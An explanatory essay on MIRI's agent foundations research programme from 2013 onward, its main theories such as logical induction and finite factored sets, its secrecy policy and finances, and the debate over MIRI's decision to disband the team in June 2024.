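# Where MIRI's agent foundations researchers went, and what the break-up did to their work

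## Agent foundations research at MIRI from 2013 to 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to speed up the development of such systems, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2013 its main approach was agent foundations, the attempt to define goal-directed reasoners and prove things about them, whatever they are made of, as groundwork for aligning very capable AI.

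MIRI employed a small group for agent foundations research until June 2024, when it ended the team because it had concluded that technical work was going too slowly to avert disaster. The members became independent researchers. How the break-up affected their work depends on what they had been doing before and how closely they had worked together at MIRI. The publications only partly show this, because MIRI kept much of its research private.

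### An agent inside its world

MIRI published its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. The most accessible account of the problems it set out came in 2018, in an illustrated write-up that two MIRI researchers then turned into a paper, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). *Embedded Agency* compares two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons, sees pixels, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

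Existing theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI considers only computable environments, and no computer could run AIXI itself, so it could never be part of an environment it considers.

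Emmy has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, is made of the same stuff, and can reason about and alter herself. Demski and Garrabrant draw four research problems from her situation. Decision theory has to explain what it means for Emmy to choose the best action when her choice is itself a fact about the world and the actions she rejects never happen. A theory of embedded world-models has to explain how she can reason well with a model that leaves out most of the world. Robust delegation concerns building a more capable successor that still serves the original goals. It includes the researchers' work on "tiling", the preservation of goals through self-modification. Subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that start to pursue their own goals.

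MIRI wanted this research to help people think clearly about its topics, and nobody there expected to build the answers into a product. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called this aim "deconfusion" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) and compared it to the history of the concept of infinity. Students today avoid the nonsense that the best mathematicians of 1700 talked about infinity, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. When the aim is deconfusion, a good result leaves an outsider with little to measure.

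### Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

One puzzle shows the style of the research. Suppose an agent knows that a computer program calculates the 87,653rd digit of pi, but has not had time to run it. How confident should the agent be that the digit is a 7?

An agent that hasn't computed a particular digit of pi should, by common sense, give a 10 percent probability to its being a 7. Probability theory doesn't allow this, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). In logic, any statement implies a true one, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same argument forces the probability down to zero. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must therefore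 already know every digit of pi. One can suspend the law until somebody has proved the implication, but that doesn't determine what probability the agent should use until then.

Starting from a guess about mathematics and updating it as proofs come in does not fix the problem, for a reason that goes back to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so the starting guess contains no correct hypothesis, and the agent's beliefs swing widely instead of settling. The difficulty extends well beyond pi, because an agent smaller than its world might know the laws of physics perfectly and still be unable to compute most of what follows from them.

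Logical induction was the group's answer. In this framework, each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the day's prices. A theorem prover gradually settles which sentences are true. A "trader" is any program that efficiently computes a betting strategy based on the prices. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world that the theorems proved so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if, over all the days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

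Suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" kept dropping to 8 cents for ever larger n, and no efficient program could find a pattern in the digits. A trader could buy at 8 cents whenever the price fell that low, holding no more than one unsettled share in total. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would earn two cents a share on average, forever. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price must approach 10 cents. Other trades are profitable whatever the sentence means. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to less than a dollar, buying both is a sure profit.

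Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the condition. They proved that its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit, that it recognises patterns among theorems long before it could check them one by one, and that it forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The last property usually risks paradox, as with the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The algorithm avoids this because traders must adjust their bets continuously as prices move, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

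The algorithm is only a partial solution, as "Logical Induction" says. It is far too slow to use, and no computable bound limits how long its good properties take to appear. Nobody can direct it to work on a particular conjecture. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. Decision theory needs such answers because an agent considering an action it provably won't take is reasoning from a contradiction. Still, before 2016 nobody could write down a computable rule with all of its good properties, and for Soares that change mattered more than any theorem in the paper.

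### The engineering push and the policy of secrecy

In 2017 MIRI shifted its emphasis to new lines of research, which grew out of ideas of Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. It announced them in *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* and promised to keep working on the agent foundations agenda as well. A year later, Soares described staff writing software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and looking for a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks. The new work appealed partly because it could employ good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations had depended on a rare type of mathematician. Soares thought the purpose was unchanged, and warned that anyone uninterested in logical inductors would probably not like the new work either.

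In the same post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. He argued that writing up results takes time and that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders. He also warned that a real insight into alignment might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner, and that it is hard to tell in advance which insights would. Researchers who worried about this had begun to avoid whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

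Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess recruits, reduce criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and lose MIRI chances to collaborate with outsiders who cared about the same questions, which he called "a real cost". He expected MIRI to offset some of the harm to recruitment but to bear most of the other losses in full. These were forecasts by someone defending the policy, and they do not measure how much exchange it prevented. A footnote in the post gives some idea of the effect on writing. In it, Soares says that he has solved the original version of the tiling problem, that a paper will be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and that he no longer puts much time into papers.

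The push ended two years later. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He could not say whether the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject was to blame, but progress had been too slow for the time he thought remained. Some of the project's staff left.

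That verdict applied to the engineering programme. Agent foundations had run alongside it, and MIRI did not declare it a failure in 2020. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation scaled back its alignment work in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. Its total yearly spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI continued to support agent foundations through those years, on a smaller scale.

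### What the researchers published after logical induction

*Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also served as an outline of MIRI's alignment research. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) records that when Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of forecasting each year's progress, he sorted this research into five categories. Four of them are the problems that he and Demski later described using the example of Emmy.

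Garrabrant's next large project, Cartesian frames, questioned the usual assumption that the boundary between an agent and its environment is already given. He published the theory in 2020 as a series of online posts, followed by a shorter version for philosophers, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021). A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair, so it can be written as a table. *Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a driver who chooses between the seaside road and the highway when the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny, which makes a table of six outcomes. Many such tables can describe the same worlds, each with a different boundary around the agent. The theory's rules for moving between tables define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is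 part of a company. In the same way, the theory treats a person who has made a binding promise as a smaller agent within the one who was still free to choose.

Finite factored sets, which Garrabrant published alone, concern time and causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer from statistics which variables come before which, but his method requires a list of variables chosen in advance. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with only a set of possible worlds and asks which variables are basic.

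His example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. One can factor the four possible worlds into colour and digit, since each combination of the two picks out exactly one world. One can equally well factor them into colour and "bleen", where bleen means "blue and 0, or green and 1". The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are colour and digit, colour's history contains only colour, while bleen's contains both. Garrabrant defines colour as earlier than bleen because its history is a proper subset of bleen's. Variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factors. His main theorem states that a conditional version of orthogonality holds exactly when the variables are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that fits the factors.

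Data can therefore be evidence against a factoring. If colour and digit are independent and 0 turns up more often than 1, then colour and bleen are correlated, so they cannot be the two factors. This partly formalises the intuition that colour is a natural concept and bleen a contrived one. Garrabrant and others later extended the theory into factored space models.

In November 2022 Garrabrant began another series of posts, on geometric rationality (Garrabrant, 2022), his name for techniques that maximise the expected logarithm of a quantity instead of its average. If a gambler has an even chance of tripling a stake or losing it, betting everything yields a gain on average. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm always keeps something back. The series applies the idea to bargaining, exploration and the fair treatment of minorities, and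 openly breaks with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard definition of rational choice under risk.

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI named it and Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of that year.

| Work | Date | Authors | Joint or single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 2016 | Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares, Jessica Taylor | Joint paper; Garrabrant developed the idea |
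| *Embedded Agency* | 2018, enlarged 2020 | Demski, Garrabrant | Joint |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | Kosoy, Appel | Joint |
| Cartesian frames | Posts 2020, paper 2021 | Garrabrant; Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild joined him for the paper | Single theory, joint paper |
| Finite factored sets | 2021 | Garrabrant | Single |
| Geometric rationality | From 2022 | Garrabrant | Single |

### Shared questions, separate theories

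The group worked most collectively around 2016. MIRI wanted a reasoner about mathematics to notice both logical relations between unproved claims and statistical regularities, such as those in the digits of pi. Each requirement was fairly easy to meet alone, but the simple methods for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Three papers from that year addressed parts of the problem. Garrabrant is credited on all three, Demski and Soares on two each, and Fallenstein and Taylor on one each. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to meet both requirements at once. So even the group's best-known joint result began with one person, though colleagues had helped formulate the problem and had tried to solve it themselves.

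No item on the later list has five authors, or more than two from MIRI's own circle. When MIRI asked its researchers and associates to pick their highlights of 2020, Demski, Evan Hubinger and Stuart Armstrong chose work from three separate programmes. Demski picked four pieces on the theory of probability, values and decisions, Hubinger picked work on proposals for aligning systems built with machine learning, and Armstrong, an associate based in Oxford, picked work on learning human preferences. Demski did connect his picks to earlier shared work, describing one of his essays as partly an explanation of "the older logical induction result".

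Other signs suggest that the researchers stayed in steady contact. In his 2021 paper, Garrabrant thanks Appel and Sam Eisenstat for comments, as he and his co-authors had in the 2016 logical induction paper. He also thanks Benson-Tilsen and Critch, two of those co-authors. The last part of the 2021 paper returns to the group's older problems. Garrabrant shows that a set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without the information about which factor is the agent. He says that the theory of factored sets captures time, which the older theory of Cartesian frames mostly failed to do. He hopes to use the newer theory to find causal order among mathematical facts, starting from a logical inductor's probabilities. He says an obstacle is that the method cannot handle the pattern that arises when four worlds are equally likely, in which colour, digit and bleen are all independent of one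 another in pairs.

The published record is therefore consistent with a group who shared questions and vocabulary and read one another's drafts, but mostly built their theories alone. Every entry in the table except infra-Bayesianism involved Garrabrant. By 2020, however, most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, and MIRI itself called the public part "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". There may have been far more joint work, or more projects that led nowhere, than the papers show.

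### The 2021 summit with the Topos Institute

The researchers kept some contact with outsiders despite the secrecy. In May 2021, a summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions" brought them together with specialists in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through their relations to one another. The summit grew out of exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute, a research organisation that applies category theory, and ran online for three hours a day, two days a week, for three weeks. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* records that people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and elsewhere joined the two hosts.

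The two communities' mathematics overlapped in places. Garrabrant lectured on finite factored sets, Armstrong on Cartesian frames and his own generalised models, and Valeria de Paiva on Chu objects, which are closely related to Chu spaces. Cartesian frames are themselves Chu spaces. The communities differed more in their habits of thought. Hirsh, the official recorder, noticed that when somebody from AI safety proposed a way to solve a problem, somebody else, usually a category theorist, would often respond by taking apart the concept the problem rested on. Hirsh thought the summit was very successful at introducing the two communities to each other, but that impression was formed at the event and is little evidence of lasting collaboration. The organisers did post recordings of most of the lectures online, including Garrabrant's, at a time when MIRI kept most of its research private.

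## Why MIRI ended the team in 2024

At the start of 2024, MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research. In that January's strategy update (MIRI, 2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out objectives in policy, communications and research. MIRI would try to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. It would explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support that policy aim, and it would keep funding a range of research, including technical alignment work. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on, but he wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research team.

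The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI again promised to support "various technical research programs", but said its top priority was public communication and policy change.

### The June announcement and the rejected alternatives

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it within MIRI. As AI capabilities advanced, both became more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available, and they turned to other priorities. The team had depended on their confidence in the work, and apparently no other senior leader was willing to take over as sponsor.

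MIRI's leaders considered keeping a connection with the team by giving it a new focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under that arrangement, the group would not have needed its own legal entity, because MIRI would have received and administered donations earmarked for agent foundations. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop and what effects it may have. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but did not explain why it rejected these options, saying only that parting ways "made the most sense".

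In a footnote to the January update, Lisa Thiergart, a recent senior hire who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the decision to rank research below policy and communications. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. Some of this work would be experimental, and some would draw on MIRI's experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks. She also expected that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would have more impact than regulation over the next one to three years.

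Thiergart's proposal would have moved the team from its existing programme, on subjects such as decision theory and the nature of time, to questions that governments were asking. MIRI has not said whether this was the new focus its leaders later considered, or whether the researchers would have accepted it.

### The case for stopping

MIRI did not publish a full defence of the decision. Its statements from January and June nevertheless contain an argument with three premises:

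1. AI systems capable of causing human extinction may arrive soon.
2. Agent foundations is unlikely to yield enough before they do.
3. MIRI should put its effort where it can still affect the outcome.

Bourgon reported a poll from the fall of 2023 in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence, as defined for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who answered 52. People who choose to work at MIRI are not a neutral sample, so the poll is weak evidence of when such systems will arrive. It is better evidence of what the staff believed a few months before the team left.

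By 2024, MIRI had been working on agent foundations for roughly nine years. Its researchers had produced several theories, but nobody could yet apply any of them to a real AI system. MIRI judged that the whole alignment field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what the problem required. Anyone who agreed would expect another decade at the same pace to fall short too. Because its engineering push had failed, MIRI had no other technical programme that its leaders had much hope for.

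This reasoning assumes that progress is fairly steady. One commenter on MIRI's update argued that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, after a period in which outsiders see somebody doing "some weird thing over there". Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but it was Einstein who took the last step in 1905. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their failure so far is poor evidence that the problem is out of reach.

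Physics has sometimes moved quickly after being stuck, but a list of famous breakthroughs can't show how often this happens. The commenter also proposed supporting more people with unfamiliar starting points. That is an argument against giving up on theory in general, but a weaker argument for keeping a team whose members had worked together on related questions for years. Another doubt about the second premise has grown since 2024, because AI tools now speed up theoretical work.

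The third premise depended on a comparison. Even if agent foundations had value, MIRI had a case for ending the team if the same effort would do more good in policy. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed less likely still. The public response to AI risk had changed in 2023. The heads of leading AI companies and hundreds of scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI had not expected this much interest.

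Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, which counted against the research even if there was plenty of time. They thought humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for example by "uploading" (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares thought this would also help regulators, who may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume work on AI, because enhancement is much less risky and its success is easier to recognise.

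On this view, extra decades would not be enough for the team's research to succeed, because the main obstacle is the researchers' ability. This was not MIRI's official position, and Bourgon noted that his colleagues differed in how hopeful they were about technical work. MIRI did not plan to work on human enhancement itself. When commenters on MIRI's update asked about this, the answer was that it was more likely to encourage others to do so.

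### Who would use the time that a pause provides?

Readers objected to the June decision as soon as MIRI announced it. They argued that a pause in AI development is valuable only if somebody uses the extra time. If people will have to solve alignment eventually, they asked, why would MIRI decline even to handle donations for researchers who are trying? The objection holds even if human intelligence should be enhanced first, since the enhanced researchers would presumably benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

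MIRI's own reasoning partly supports the objection. In January, Bourgon had written that alignment research would probably not have enough time to produce results unless policy gave the field more. If MIRI's policy succeeds, researchers will have that time. The first premise of the case for stopping would then no longer apply, and the second would have to rest on doubts about the theory or the people working on it.

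A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more kinds in future, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee personally thought it was good on balance that the research existed. MIRI remained open to projects inside and outside alignment, whether or not they needed a pause to pay off. A project had to be promising, and either suit MIRI or be unlikely to happen elsewhere.

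This reply explains why MIRI stopped paying the researchers' salaries. It does less to explain why MIRI would not act as their fiscal sponsor and hold other people's money for them, because that depends more on the donors' hope in a project than on the sponsor's. Sponsorship takes up staff time and makes the sponsor legally responsible for how a group spends its money. It would also have publicly associated the researchers with MIRI's politics, which might have put off some funders. These are plausible reasons for not sponsoring the group, but MIRI gave none of them.

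Someone who accepts MIRI's premises could also answer that the campaign for a pause is urgent and that theory can wait until governments have agreed to one. The harder it would be to rebuild the team later, the weaker this answer is. If suitable mathematicians are as rare as Soares thought, replacing a dispersed group may take years, and the early part of any pause would go to finding and training people.

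### Whether money was a reason

MIRI did not mention money when it announced that it was parting with the team. Its audited accounts show whether it could have afforded to keep the team. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. Total spending includes management and fundraising, and net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

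| Year | Research | Outreach | Total spending | Grants and donations received | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 12.4 |

MIRI was spending money donated in earlier years, but it had enough to keep paying the researchers for some time. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show contributions of $25.8 million in 2021, more than three times the previous year's total. At the end of 2023, six months before the researchers left, MIRI's net assets equalled more than two and a half years of spending. ProPublica lists about $207,000 in pay and benefits for Garrabrant in 2023. Five researchers at that rate would have cost about $1 million a year, or a seventh of what MIRI spent.

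Its leaders did have some cause for caution. Net assets were falling by more than $4 million a year, and few donations were coming in. MIRI also did not know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy. Later in 2024, it disclosed that it had expected earlier that year to fall below its target of two years' reserves. It stayed above the target because it spent less than planned and the stock market did well. By the time of that disclosure, it projected year-end reserves of $16 million and had dropped its plans for a fundraiser.

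A shortage of money may therefore have added to the pressure to choose between programmes, but it did not force MIRI to end this one. It also cannot explain why MIRI rejected fiscal sponsorship, under which other donors would have paid the researchers. MIRI had such an arrangement with AI Impacts at the time, and held $417,000 for it at the end of 2023 and $166,000 a year later.

MIRI's financial accounts fit the reasons it gave in public. Between 2023 and 2025, research fell from 72 percent of its spending to 23 percent, while spending on outreach quadrupled and total spending rose. Annual research spending fell by $3.3 million, far more than the team is likely to have cost, so MIRI must have cut other research as well.

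MIRI's reserves later grew, but it did not announce a return to agent foundations. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million, $6 million short of two years' reserves, and held its first fundraiser since 2019. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). The gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and MIRI said that it could now hire and carry out ambitious plans with more confidence. By then the researchers had been independent for about two years, so the lack of an announcement is only modest evidence about what MIRI would have done with more money in 2024.

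### The alignment research MIRI has kept

In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but it did not describe the work or name the people doing it. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, with $2.3 million for research. The research money also pays for most of MIRI's governance work, so only part of it goes to alignment.

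MIRI also seems to have stopped paying outsiders to do such research, judging by its accounts. It gave $119,000 in research grants in 2024 and nothing in 2025. Its spending on salaries for research staff, including those who work on governance, fell from $2.3 million in 2024 to $1.3 million in 2025.

MIRI's official descriptions of its research are an unreliable guide to what research remains there. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes the research programme as technical work in the service of AI governance and lists publications on evaluating AI systems and ways to verify international agreements. It does not mention agent foundations, although MIRI employed the team for half of that year. The notes to the 2025 accounts, however, still say that MIRI pursues its mission by studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".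 The same sentence appears in the accounts for 2023, before the team left.

A former manager of MIRI's communications team wrote in 2026 that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, though this research had become a much smaller part of its work. Her reason was that MIRI does not want to halt AI research forever, so it will eventually need a technical solution to alignment. Readers had made a similar argument to MIRI in 2024.

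## Opposed views of what the break-up meant

People who followed the team's research disagreed about how much its dissolution mattered. Some thought that theorists need an institution of their own, and that MIRI's retreat had damaged the whole approach. Others thought the researchers would do better working publicly on separate agendas than inside a secretive organisation. A third group, including an early contributor to the theory, doubted that it was relevant enough to real AI systems for the break-up to matter much. These views imply different outcomes after June 2024, so the researchers' later record can help decide between them.

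### An institution for theorists

When MIRI announced the decision in its newsletter, one commenter thought it a serious mistake and drafted, but never published, an open letter against it. The commenter argued that there may be a period when AI systems can do much of the work of alignment research and people can still control them. Somebody would then have to decide which questions are worth giving to the AI systems, and theorists who had already spent years on those questions would be ready to do so.

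After talking with the team, the commenter no longer thought the researchers belonged at MIRI, but had not changed their mind about the value of the work. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money, control its own budget and choose its own agenda, whereas at MIRI the researchers depended on leaders who no longer expected the work to succeed. The commenter therefore spent several weeks looking for a fiscal sponsor and advising the team on forming an organisation. Another reader thought the split would also leave MIRI freer to take controversial positions, and make it easier for the researchers to approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

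Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI used to fund, argues that MIRI's retreat also harmed theorists outside the team. Because MIRI had pioneered the field and promoted its agenda, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed when MIRI seemed to declare defeat. Its extreme pessimism discouraged people too, she says, since anyone who believed MIRI had little reason to try, and might as well assume it was wrong.

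Kosoy thinks people were wrong to draw that conclusion, because MIRI had made important progress but missed the chance to do much more. In her view, MIRI was something of an echo chamber, gave its founders' ideas too much weight and was badly organised. It also neglected relevant research by outsiders in fields such as learning theory, complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory computations need) and control theory (the study of how to steer a system using feedback). She mostly did not feel comfortable saying this while on MIRI's payroll, although MIRI never pressed her to keep quiet.

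Her remedy is a separate community with its own organisations, conferences, discussion forums, university labs and training, and perhaps journals. Most of its members would need doctorate-level knowledge. They would combine mathematical theory with experiments to test the theorists' hypotheses. They would talk to the rest of AI safety but stay distinct enough to develop ideas together.

Kosoy's criticisms give some reason to discount MIRI's verdict on the field, and Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, gives another. He points out that MIRI once planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. MIRI badly overestimated its prospects then, so its later pessimism could also be mistaken.

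It is harder to show that MIRI's pessimism discredited agent foundations, because the approach was already unpopular with the field's dominant funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey explained that he did not want to give MIRI much money partly because its agenda "has not gained much support among AI researchers". That year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million, according to Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective on the alignment field. Ngo, who took up agent foundations around 2024 after working in machine learning and AI governance, blames Open Philanthropy for following the tastes of researchers who did not yet take the dangers of advanced AI seriously.

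If theorists need an institution, those without one after 2024 should write fewer joint papers, train fewer newcomers, and either leave the field or move to problems that existing funders like. Researchers with a stable organisation should be more likely to keep working together. If Kosoy is also right about MIRI's influence, interest in agent foundations should have fallen among people who never worked at MIRI.

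### Separate agendas and public work

The commenter who had drafted the open letter hoped the team would eventually unite around a leadership structure and perhaps an agenda. Another reader agreed that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers was the right start, but thought nobody should aim for a common agenda. This reader wanted the organisation to handle administration and make it easy to work together. If the researchers' interests then converged, that would probably be a good sign, but it should be "a downstream consequence of exploration". The first commenter mostly accepted this and did not want the organisation to push people onto the same research either.

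The case for separate agendas depends on how little anyone knows about the subject. Altair (2025) admits in *Agent foundations* that researchers have not settled which mathematical objects they should study. A common agenda would commit everyone to one guess, whereas five researchers with five approaches are more likely to include one who has guessed well. The drawback is that fewer people know each theory well enough to find its mistakes or extend it.

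Abram Demski had a different reason to welcome some of the change. In August 2024, about a month after losing his job, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The researchers had always supposed that if they produced something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew what. He also thought secret research is much slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. Some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to write more for online forums, perhaps publish academic papers, and open more of his research calls to the public.

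Demski offered his view as an impression from personal experience, and Nate Soares had argued the opposite when he introduced the secrecy policy. Demski's complaint is about secrecy, not about having an employer, and MIRI could publish everything under a different policy, as could a new institute. Independence does not guarantee openness either, since Demski warned that his plans might depend on his next employer.

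Readers of Ngo's retrospective also raised Soares's old worry that a real insight might speed up dangerous AI. One suggested that the classical theory of rational choice had already advanced AI by giving engineers a clear idea of "reward" to train systems on. Ngo has intuitions about why theory helps alignment more than it helps companies build more capable AI, but he said he still had to bridge a "deep gap" in his argument.

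If separate, public work is better at this stage, the former team members should have kept working on the questions they cared about, published more, and found collaborators outside the old group. When one person's results proved useful, others should have taken them up without anyone organising it. A rise in publications alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers may have written just as much at MIRI and kept it private. Corrections or extensions by outsiders would be stronger evidence. If each theory still had only its author working on it several years later, that would count against relying on independent work to converge.

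### The theory's links to real AI

In his retrospective, Ngo praised agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. One reader who liked the essay objected to that description. The reader had joined the field very early, and a paper on "Löbian cooperation" cites them for its main result.

The result concerns two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Both cooperate, although each might seem to need the other to go first. If a proof that both cooperate exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate is true. The programs' logic can prove this conditional. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true"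 can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and each program finds it.

Today's AI systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs about each other's code. The early contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the systems companies are now building, and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. The contributor left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money or prestige. On this view, MIRI's decision was sad for the people involved but did very little harm to AI safety.

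Another reader doubted that the research could ever become relevant. This reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics, so any such theory would have to rest on wildly unrealistic simplifications. The reader thought it would be more useful to study human intelligence more closely.

Ngo replied that people could have said the same before every great simplification. Motion looked too complicated for a law as short as F = ma until Newton, as life did for natural selection until Darwin. The best theories compress the world so much that almost nobody can imagine them beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether a subject is inherently messy or just not yet understood. Ngo accepted that some fields have stayed messy. Another participant added that only a few academics and MIRI had come close to trying to find a simple theory of intelligence, a tiny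 effort compared with the work on deep learning.

Ngo's examples are a good argument against being sure that no simple theory of agents exists, but they don't show that one exists, because the field would look just as confusing if there were none to find. He also points out that he now works in agent foundations himself, which gives his praise less weight, although he was fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety.

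Alex Altair, another agent foundations researcher, has defended doing the work without experiments. He says he finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help him. He wants to understand very powerful agents, which do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test. Existing models, he argues, do not show the behaviour he is trying to explain. He needs to make sense of facts that people already have. He compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do in 1936, and Altair doubts that any experiment helped Turing do it. Researchers also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone could build the machines.

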